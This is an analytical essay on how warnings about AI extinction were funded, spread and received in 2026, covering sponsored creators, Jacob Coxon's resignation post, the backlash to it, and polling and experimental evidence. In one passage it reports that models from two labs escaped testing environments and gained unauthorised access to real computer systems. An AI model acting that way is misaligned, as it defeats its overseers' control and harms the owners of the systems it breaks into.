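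The messages also suggest more than one client. Build American AI wanted creators to warn about China, while some of the X campaigns defended selling chips to China. Many attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", and it would be odd for a group funded by OpenAI's president to pay for that. Only three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI.

Some of the articles may have been paid for as well. Four of the five from the site Trending Politics were in the "Sponsored" category. Upward News, which sells editorial advertisements, published an unsigned article praising chip sales to China, and Urban Legend's first link to it appeared within two and a half hours.

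| Payer or organiser | What it asks of creators | What viewers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | A project on an agreed subject | Creators must disclose the grant |
| Frame Fellowship | 60% of posts about AI and society | Unclear |
| ControlAI | A sponsored video | Unclear in general, though ControlAI discusses its sponsorships |
| Build American AI | A video based on suggested talking points | Some labels, often without the funder |
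| Urban Legend | A post with a tracked link | Almost nothing |

### The charge of manufactured alarm

Sacks thinks the safety groups' money explains why Americans distrust AI. In November 2025, while he was still Trump's adviser, he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires connected to effective altruism. His main evidence, reported by Roytburg (2025) in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, was a poll in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Sacks attributed the difference to "propaganda money".

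He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk. She traced much of their money to a few donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who was convicted of fraud. She estimated that these donors had given more than $1 billion in total and concluded that the movement was "top down" rather than grassroots.

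The funding is concentrated, so people should be careful about treating a long list of groups as independent voices. But the poll doesn't show that the money changed public opinion. China and the United States differ in many other ways, including their media, politics and recent economic growth. Much of the $1 billion also went to research and to elite institutions, and the drive to recruit popular creators had barely begun when Sacks made his claim.

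The public's worries also differ from the donors'. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people fear cheating, bias and job losses more than extinction. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that existential risk ranked lowest among the public's concerns about AI. Weiss-Blatt seems to agree. A post from her newsletter, excerpted on Reletter's *AI PANIC* page, said extinction narratives had "failed to resonate with the public". If so, her research supports the claim that donors paid for the alarm but undermines Sacks's claim that the alarm worked.

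Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's foundation, replied to Sacks that technology had greatly improved people's lives and that the foundation wanted to manage AI's risks so that people could enjoy the benefits. Adelstein called the network "more fragmented and less sinister" than its critics suggested, and argued that rich people's agreement about a risk is not evidence against it. He is right, but his argument doesn't answer the complaint about undisclosed influence. A month earlier, Sacks and an OpenAI executive had questioned the motives of safety advocates. Safety groups saw this as an attempt to intimidate critics, Zeff (2025) reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*.

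Weiss-Blatt also objects to how the subject is presented when the debate is in the open. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) criticised a documentary for putting the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li beside Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom she described as having written a Harry Potter fan fiction. False balance is a fair concern, but her description omits Yudkowsky's two decades of work on AI risk.

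In September 2026, the physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder said that a lobbying group had offered her a large sum to tell viewers that AI would soon destroy humanity, according to Huxiu. The group wouldn't reveal its funder and had already written the script, including which papers to cite and how frightened she should look. She refused. She said that other people were paying for optimistic messages and that most such deals remained secret.

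If Huxiu's account is accurate, that offer gave the creator far less freedom than the Future of Life Institute's published terms do. But Huxiu names neither the group nor its backer, so it is unclear whether the offer was typical or whether any known safety organisation was involved. Similar claims of hidden coordination followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that month.

Critics on the left often argue instead that these warnings serve the AI companies as a sales pitch. The personal blog fromjason.xyz accused Hank Green of repeating talking points that help a few large companies use regulation against their smaller competitors. Green had interviewed a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and accepted ControlAI's sponsorship for *SciShow*. His audience makes him unusually valuable to sponsors. Fortune (2026) put it at about 32 million subscribers across his YouTube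 channels and more than 12 million followers on social media.

The charge fits ControlAI badly, because a ban on superintelligence would stop the largest AI companies from reaching their stated goal. It is stronger against the wider movement, because Moskovitz and Tallinn, who fund many safety groups, were also early investors in Anthropic. The industry's super PACs say the regulation these groups want would favour that company. Kokotajlo told the *Post* that safety advocates weren't raising the alarm to help the AI companies, but he saw "a real risk" of many in the movement being "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them much.

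Green said he wanted his viewers to hear a range of opinions, and pointed to unsponsored interviews with Senator Bernie Sanders and with critics of the AI companies' hype. He said he took all of these views seriously but leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". ControlAI had therefore sponsored a show whose host doubts the group's central warning. Its money probably did not buy Green's opinion, but the sponsored episode did not tell viewers what that opinion was.

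## Two viral warnings of 2026 and the reaction to them

In 2026, Matt Shumer and Jacob Coxon each published a post on X that drew more views than any of the sponsored videos. Shumer, who runs an AI company, wrote mainly about jobs, while Coxon, who had just resigned from an AI company, wrote about extinction. X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, so their audiences probably paid less attention on average than people who chose to watch a video.

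Shumer published *Something Big Is Happening* in February. He compared that month with February 2020, when few people realized that Covid was about to change their lives. He wrote that the newest models could already do the technical part of his job, and that people in other office jobs should expect the same within a few years. He advised them to use the best AI systems every day and to put their finances in order. The essay had tens of millions of views within days.

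Gary Marcus, who had also criticised AI 2027, replied that Shumer gave no data showing that AI could write complicated programs without mistakes. He pointed out that the METR measurements Shumer relied on require an AI to succeed at a task only half the time. Shumer also sells AI software, so he stood to gain if readers took his advice. He may still have been right about jobs, but he gave readers little evidence beyond his account of his own work.

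### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years on pre-training research. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on GPT-4o, according to Gizmodo, then moved to Anthropic in 2026. He resigned four months later, on 8 September, and explained why on X the same day.

He wrote that people who build AI "earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He said that executives and senior researchers chose their words to sound sensible in the press but told him in private that they were afraid. He accused both of his former employers of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He expected AI systems to soon be able to hack anything and acquire real power and resources.

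Coxon's most quoted sentence is about his colleagues' beliefs. He gave no probability of his own, and "could" is consistent with a risk of 1% or 50%.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that night that Coxon was correct. His own estimate of the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade was more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems that may become more capable than their supervisors, added that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years. He said the more senior employees were generally more concerned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported all three statements the next day.

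Hubinger's estimate is high even among specialists, whose median answer in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey was 5%. Marks's remark about seniority would be easy to check with an anonymous survey of staff, but he didn't cite one.

Coxon was more measured in an interview on 9 September, which Axios published as *Scoop* (2026). He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing its models. He also thought that colleagues were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this helped them justify pushing ahead. His post had said that neither company was acting responsibly. The post and the interview are compatible if he considers the race itself irresponsible, but most people who saw the post will not have read the interview.

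Many people were already concerned about AI when he posted. That summer, about a week apart, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some tests while they added monitoring, PBS reported. In July more than 1,000 employees of AI laboratories had endorsed finding ways to pace the development of the most advanced systems, according to Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026). A few days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, had said that AI was speeding into a frightening phase.

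| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI and Anthropic announce that models escaped from tests |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns and posts on X; Hubinger and Marks agree with him |
| 9 September | Geoffrey Hinton calls Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" on the BBC |
| By 14 September | Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk call for a slowdown |
| 17–21 September | Critics publish attacks on the groups that warn about AI |
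| 24 September | A report alleges that a public-relations firm booked Coxon's interviews |
| 25 September | Johnston publishes his analysis of the backlash |

The heads of the companies answered largely by agreeing that development should slow down. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made his case in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Their agreement addresses the danger Coxon described, but it is a poor answer to his accusation that the companies were racing in spite of it. On 9 September, Axios had described them as going "full speed ahead" while they "practically beg for regulation or a global pause". An executive can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first, which is what Coxon was complaining about.

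### What readers were told

Coxon's post had over 115 million views by the day after he published it, more than 150 million by 10 September and 173 million by 25 September. About two-thirds of the total came in the first day or so. Fortune reported that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, and one person can account for several. Nobody outside X knows how many people saw the post or read it to the end.

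Reporters generally quoted Hubinger accurately, but some of their summaries were less precise. Axios began by saying that three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade". Coxon did mean the end of the decade, about 2030. Hubinger's estimate covers the next ten years, to 2036, and he didn't say how much of the risk came before 2030. Axios also said that nobody was warning of an imminent high-level threat, although it had just quoted Marks saying that extinction could come in the next few years.

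According to the summary of *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Hubinger said that Anthropic "has no plan yet". He actually said that it had no plan for making a superintelligence safe, which is a narrower claim but still alarming.

It is unclear why this warning spread so much further than earlier ones. Fortune (2026) counted at least four times since 2023 that more senior people had said much the same, and attributed the difference to the post's reach and the political climate. Replies from Anthropic's staff may also have helped it spread. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, found them more shocking than the resignation, because former employees had made such claims before (Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*).

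Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research suggesting that AI's importance to Americans rose more in one week than in the previous year. But three of the industry's most famous executives called for a slowdown in those same few days, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to Coxon.

### Warnings as advertising

Critics of AI companies have long argued that warnings of catastrophe are a sales pitch. After Coxon's resignation, Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, gave the most careful version of this argument in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026). He accepts that the danger may be real, but points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. He argues that investors will pay that much only for an extraordinarily powerful technology, and that the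 power to end civilisation makes AI sound like one. He jokes that an AI that can do that can surely handle some work emails. He concludes that the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

Axios reported a harsher accusation, that the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour the largest firms. Its reporters answered that they had been talking for months to dozens of people inside the companies, who had sounded increasingly frightened.

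People who have left the companies are a better test, because they no longer depend on them for a salary. Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before their shares vest, or become theirs to keep, and Coxon left after four. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he isn't completely disinterested, but he publicly accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Someone who cared mainly about money would have stayed at Anthropic until the shares vested in November.

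Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit terms, and Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers. Axios noted that people who resigned from Google over safety had left after years of work and had presumably kept their stock. Their departures are weaker evidence than Coxon's or Kokotajlo's that money isn't the motive. Still, it is hard to see why several people would give up well-paid jobs, and in some cases risk large sums, to advertise a company they had left.

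Statements by Hubinger and Marks are less useful evidence on this point because both still work for Anthropic. But few marketing departments would want the head of alignment science to say publicly that the company isn't clearly on track to solve the problem.

None of this refutes Serazio, who never accused Coxon of lying. He is arguing about how investors and customers respond to warnings, whatever the speaker intended, but he has no measurements of their responses. Some of his own evidence counts against his argument. He calls AI "deeply unpopular", and the commercials he describes, from more than seventy he has studied, offer help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies. If companies believed that warnings of extinction helped sell their products, they would presumably mention the risk in their advertising.

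AI stocks also fell in the days after the warnings. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the warnings work as a sales pitch, because shares fall for many reasons and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had yet sold shares to the public. A fairer test would be to show investors the same company prospectus with and without a warning of extinction, and ask what they would pay for the shares.

Philip Ball also blamed the industry, arguing in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that AI companies had been allowed to set the terms of debate. He wrote that they drew on old stories about intelligent machines and cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else could understand. They had done it so well that they now seemed to believe it themselves. Ball thought critics should challenge this framing instead of arguing about probabilities.

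The history in Ball's article doesn't fit this claim well. He traces the warnings to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, to Stephen Hawking, and to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, none of whom ran an AI company. Kokotajlo told Glenn Beck that fear of catastrophe was part of the founding story of DeepMind and OpenAI. If so, the companies took the idea from outsiders and spread it, which is different from imposing it. Ball is more convincing when he complains that journalists rarely asked Coxon and Hubinger where their claims came from.

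### Distraction, distrust and a lack of answers

Natasha Lennard didn't think the executives' sincerity mattered much. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026), published in *The Intercept*, argues that talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with harms AI already causes, and mentions data centres and military AI. Lennard found the timing suspicious because the chief executives spoke just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms.

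The timing has a simpler explanation, since the executives spoke within weeks of the test escapes and within days of Coxon's post. The escapes also make it harder to separate future dangers from present ones. A model breaking into a real computer system is already a problem, and it is the kind of behaviour that people who fear a loss of control have predicted. Lennard's broader claim is about where attention goes, and researchers have tested this in experiments.

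Public Citizen, an American consumer-rights group, also believed the warning but blamed the companies for the danger. Its *Concerns over AI Corporations' Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch* called the researchers' warnings "dire" and repeated Coxon's point about AI systems reaching outside computers. Newport's title is angrier, and its word "threatened" is unfair to Hubinger, who was describing a risk he works to reduce. But if senior staff think their industry has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, outsiders can reasonably ask why anyone lets it continue. People who respond like this are not being sold anything, which weakens the claim that the warnings are a sales pitch.

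In *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, the *Irish Times* columnist Hugh Linehan (2026) complained that the coverage left people "uncomfortably short on answers", and there is plenty to support that. Axios told its readers that it seemed reckless not to take the insiders seriously, then called their warnings vague and "impossible to validate or appraise". Both statements may be true, but together they leave readers no way to judge the warnings except by whether they trust the people giving them.

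When Hinton said on the BBC programme *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was not unreasonable, the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god", according to Ball. She could have asked how anybody arrives at such a number. Hubinger had published his estimate in a short post without showing how he reached it, and Hinton added only that it seemed plausible to him. But anyone who doubted AI 2027's dates could open its supplements and run the code, as Peter Johnson did.

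A reporter who covers AI made a more practical complaint in Fortune, writing that such posts leave people "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". Some viewers of the 80,000 Hours film had said the same, though that film at least ended with a list of suggestions.

### The public-relations firm

On 24 September the technology publication Pirate Wires alleged that a public-relations firm called DEY. had been booking Coxon's interviews, although he had insisted that he wasn't working with any third-party organisation (summary on X, *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*, 2026). According to Pirate Wires, the firm represents many of the best-known people who warn about AI. One source, said to have direct knowledge, claimed that DEY. had arranged in advance for Soares to give interviews that coincided with Coxon's announcement.

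Pirate Wires does not name its sources for any of these claims. Its summary reports Coxon's earlier denial but includes no response from him or the firm to the new allegation. The conservative site RedState ran the story the next day under a headline that referred to "receipts" (Smith (2026), in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*), although Pirate Wires had mentioned sources but no documents.

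It matters when the firm started work. Someone whose post has just had 100 million views will be swamped with requests, and hiring a publicist to handle them would be unremarkable. If Coxon hired the firm after he issued his denial, the denial may have been true when he made it. The claim about Soares is more serious because it would mean that the firm knew about the resignation beforehand. Coxon certainly planned some of the publicity, since he gave the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted, as Gizmodo noted, but he could have arranged that himself with one email.

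Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long worked towards AGI, had gone further nine days before Pirate Wires. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argued that Coxon already belonged to an organised movement that feared AI when he joined OpenAI, and that the movement later helped him choose when to speak. Goertzel rejected the picture of Coxon as a programmer frightened by his own work, but thought his fear was sincere.

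If Goertzel is right, Coxon's resignation is weaker evidence than it first seemed. A researcher who was afraid from the start gives outsiders less reason to think he saw something frightening than one who changed his mind after seeing the technology up close. If Coxon misled people about his publicist, it would also be fair to trust him less about what colleagues told him in private. But two of those colleagues had already confirmed in public that they feared extinction, so the evidence for their fear doesn't depend on his word.

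### The campaign against the warnings

Critics of the safety groups also published articles that month. On 17 September the *Washington Examiner* ran *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), whose title is its main charge. Four days later, Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compared AI safety experts to the researchers who once advised social media companies on disinformation. It objected to proposals to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, and singled out METR because its chief executive had argued for open borders and because it works with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the federal government.

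Questions about the movement's funding are fair, and several of its main donors did invest early in Anthropic. The complaint about METR's chief executive is much weaker. Someone's opinion of immigration doesn't affect their ability to time a programmer or measure how often an AI fails, and Foundation for Freedom Online identified no mistake in METR's measurements in its summary of the case.

The White House also reposted a Pentagon account's statement that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism" around the time that President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. David Sacks had already made this argument ten months before Coxon resigned, when he complained of "propaganda money", Fortune reported.

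Tyler Johnston, of the watchdog group The Midas Project, tried to find out who was behind the attacks on AI safety advocates. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts that had made such attacks. He then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine rose sharply just after Coxon's resignation.

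Johnston concluded that much of the backlash came from an overlapping network of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry or its political groups. He named Leading the Future, its backer Andreessen Horowitz, and two other advocacy groups, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. He also named frequent posters with no known ties to the industry, including Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, and a critic on the left, Jim Stewartson, who considers the fears to be hype from the industry.

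Johnston's analysis shows that people with a financial or political interest were among the loudest critics, but not that they coordinated. After a post with 173 million views, every argument about AI safety would become more common, even if nobody had organised it. People in the same political circle also read and repeat each other without being told to. Johnston picked the accounts because they were making these arguments, so he can't say what share of all the criticism on X came from the industry's allies. He could have compared the linked accounts with the unlinked ones to see whether the linked ones started earlier or used the same phrases, since matching phrases on the same morning would be much harder to explain as coincidence.

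He has a side in the dispute, as Pirate Wires' sources may have, but he agreed that well-funded groups were trying hard to publicise AI risk and deserved scepticism. He argued that the accusation "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". His evidence is easier to check than Pirate Wires' because the posts are public. Pirate Wires made a more specific claim, about one firm and one man, and either side could settle it by publishing a contract or a few dated emails.

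Johnston had found more direct evidence of an industry operation that spring. In April, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode received an email from a "Michael Chen", who said he was a reporter for a site called The Wire by Acutus. The email gave the title of an article that supposedly hadn't been written yet and offered only a written interview, with loaded questions. Calvin forwarded the email to Johnston, who concluded that an AI had probably written it. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) recounts the investigation, which left the industry's side, like its critics, facing awkward questions about a public-relations firm.

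The Urban Legend campaigns that Model Republic uncovered in November had been running for over a year, and some of their articles attacked "AI doomers". Some of the hostility Coxon met may therefore have been paid for well before he became known.

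## What polls and experiments show about the effect on opinion

Most Americans say they are worried that AI could threaten humanity, but few count it among the country's most important problems. The highest figure for worry comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked adults in September how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". It found that 73% were concerned (38% very and 35% somewhat) and 11% were not concerned at all. Quinnipiac published the results three weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, when warnings about AI were in the news much more than usual.

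In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. AI 2027 is mostly about AI acting alone. The survival question doesn't distinguish between these fears, so some of the 73% may have been thinking of terrorists with a powerful chatbot rather than an autonomous AI like Agent-4.

Quinnipiac also offered four options for how fast AI companies should develop the technology, and 47% chose slowing down while 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. That is closer to the temporary pause the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023 than to the ban on superintelligence that ControlAI wants. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

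*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 25% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Majorities of both parties thought it was too quick, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

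In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development". This is better evidence of what people want than agreement that humans should control AI, which is easy to give when the question mentions no downside. However, most respondents would not notice slower AI development.

### How wording changes the answer

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys that asked about AI in different ways. He used only surveys that recruited people at random, leaving out the many online polls that anyone can join. Such polls can give very inaccurate results. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when the Pew Research Center asked its randomly recruited panel the same question.

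In all five surveys, more people were negative about AI than positive. The size of the gap depended on the answers people could choose from. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. Another 52% were more concerned than excited, and 9% were more excited. Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, with no middle answer, and 55% said harm while 34% said good. The negative share was nearly the same in both surveys, but the positive share was almost four times as large in Quinnipiac's. People with mixed feelings may lean towards optimism when they have to choose, although the two questions also differ in other ways.

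Wording matters even more when polls ask about extinction. In a March 2026 YouGov poll, 41% of Americans said they were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of the 3,008 registered voters surveyed for the magazine *The Argument* thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.

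| Survey in 2026 | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| YouGov, March | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| Jain, May–June | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Jain, May–June | AI is one of the voter's top two issues | 6% |

These figures are compatible. Someone who thinks AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone can reasonably be very concerned about that outcome and still call it unlikely. The questions also differ in wording, since "could potentially threaten" covers almost any risk and "will cause the end" sounds like a prediction. The surveys differ in date and method too. Quinnipiac's followed a summer of alarming news, and YouGov draws its samples from volunteers, which Roser avoided.

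People also answer questions they have hardly thought about. Eileen Yam, who works on Pew's surveys, told 80,000 Hours that AI is not "very front of mind" for most of the public. Pew therefore often offers "Not sure", and on some questions about a fifth of people choose it. Only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer on human survival, but some who said "somewhat concerned" might have preferred "not sure" if Quinnipiac had offered it.

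The 73% figure is still meaningful, but a campaigner who says three-quarters of Americans fear extinction from AI is claiming more than the poll supports.

### Worried, but about other things first

In Jain's survey, believing that AI was likely to cause human extinction seems to have had almost no effect on whether voters treated AI as a priority. About 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI among their top two issues. Another 2% or so thought extinction likely and did put AI in their top two, which is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely (2/27). About 4% of all voters put AI in their top two without thinking extinction likely, which is roughly 5% of those who didn't think it likely (4/73). The difference between 7% and 5% could be due to rounding.

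The title of Jain's article says these voters "don't care", which is unfair. Each voter had only two choices, so one who ranks AI third gives the same answer as one who never thinks about it. The survey also gave no date for the extinction, and a voter who expects it in 200 years has good reason to put the price of food first.

The gap is widest when pollsters ask an open question. Quinnipiac named a danger and asked people how they felt about it, so they could express concern about any number of dangers. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. To answer "AI", they have to think of it themselves and rank it above prices, immigration and everything else. Someone can be sincerely worried about AI and still name another problem.

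Very few people name AI. According to an undated note on the Metaculus forecasting question *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology*, all technology issues together made up less than 0.5% of answers, compared with 14% for immigration and 9% for inflation. AI 2027 predicted that 4% of Americans would name AI in Gallup's 2027 polling, though the figure reaches 20% in its story after the leak. The 96 forecasters on the Metaculus question fall between the two, expecting 11.7% by January 2028.

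AI 2027's prediction about public opinion may therefore have been too cautious, though nobody can check it until Gallup has done its 2027 polling. So far, opinion has moved in the predicted direction. Gizmodo reported a 2026 poll in which AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance but had risen more than any other issue in a year. Tyler Johnston cited polling that suggested an even faster rise in the week of Coxon's post. Even so, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported at the end of October that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war.

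Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed *The Argument*'s poll with Jain, feared that it would take a crisis to make AI a priority. Jain thought anyone who claimed to know the political implications of AI was lying. He compared the issue with abortion, where polls had shown that ending the constitutional right would be unpopular, but did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until it happened. If opinion on AI works the same way, current polls are a poor guide to how the public would react to a leak like the one in AI 2027.

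### Opinion before and after AI 2027

Pew Research Center has asked the same question about AI in daily life since 2021, so its results can show whether opinion changed after AI 2027 came out. The figures below are from Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026).

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
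| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all the change came between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT became popular in that period, and the open letter calling for a pause and the one-sentence statement about extinction both appeared in 2023, so the yearly figures can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the technology. AI 2027, the 80,000 Hours film about it and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* all appeared in 2025. Pew's figure for concern was 51% in 2024 and 52% in June 2026, which is no detectable change.

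Pew's question cannot rule out an effect, however. It concerns the growing use of AI in daily life, and someone could start to fear superintelligence without changing their mind about chatbots. People who were already more concerned than excited also had no way to report greater worry, so Pew's figures would stay the same if the film alarmed mainly those people.

Quinnipiac's question about daily life has the same weakness. In March, 55% of respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and in September, after Coxon's post, 53% did. The post may have changed what people thought about extinction, but it seems not to have changed their view of AI in daily life.

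YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Conservatives had plenty of chances to hear the warnings, since Glenn Beck interviewed Kokotajlo and Steve Bannon endorsed MIRI's book. If the warnings had been persuasive by themselves, conservatives should have become more worried too.

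The split looks more like ordinary party politics. A Republican administration promoted AI and mocked fears about it, which gave liberals a reason to take those fears more seriously and conservatives a reason to dismiss them. The warnings may still have supplied the argument liberals adopted. Polls can't settle this because nobody controls who hears a warning, whereas researchers running an experiment can choose at random who reads what.

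### Do extinction headlines distract people?

Critics have long claimed that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI does now. *Nature* made this argument in a 2023 editorial that called for people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public assesses risks, quotes the editorial to dispute it. Natasha Lennard repeated the distraction claim in *The Intercept* after Coxon resigned.

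The best test of the effect on opinion comes from two political scientists at the University of Zurich. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part more than once. The first, in February, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

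Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second read five about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, and the third read five about AI's benefits. The fourth, a control group, saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone between newspapers wouldn't affect the results.

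Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. They judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. The table gives the average effect of the extinction headlines, in points on the rating scale, compared with seeing no headlines.

| Rating | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
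|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would be significant | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading five extinction headlines, which takes a minute or two, made people somewhat more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. Their ratings rose by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale for this rating. If the effect had grown in proportion to the scale, it would have been about 0.56 points (0.25 × 9/4), but it was 0.31.

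Five of the six ratings in the last three rows of the table went up, though they should have fallen if extinction headlines distracted people from present harms. In the first experiment, reading about extinction made people more likely to think AI could cause immediate harm too, perhaps because alarm about one danger spread to the other.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment. It could be a contrast effect, since biased hiring software may seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments. Even if all of them were false, three or four would on average pass the usual 5% test by chance (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5). After the researchers corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed statistical significance (an adjusted P-value of 0.051, where the cut-off is 0.05).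 Only the two rises in the top row and the rise of 0.18 were clearly significant.

The third experiment is the better guide because it was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. It found a small rise of 0.11 points, whereas the second found a fall. A rough calculation from the published P-value puts the true effect between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. A small distraction effect is still possible, but one as large as 0.42 points is unlikely.

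Hoes and Gilardi also concluded that people are much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. Their evidence for this is less direct, because the three ratings don't measure concern. Participants thought AI was less capable of causing a catastrophe than immediate harms, and that a catastrophe was less likely within ten years, but they rated the two about equally significant. It is odd to rate human extinction no more significant than misinformation, and the most likely explanation is that a ten-point scale leaves too little room at the top to rate extinction higher.

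People also rated each danger separately, so they could rate all of them highly. A legislator who has time for one AI bill, or a foundation with a fixed budget, has to choose among them. In the experiments, extinction headlines mostly didn't change what individuals believed about present harms. But part of Lennard's complaint was that companies use talk of extinction to avoid dealing with the harm they do now, and evidence on that would have to come from records of how lawmakers and journalists spent their time.

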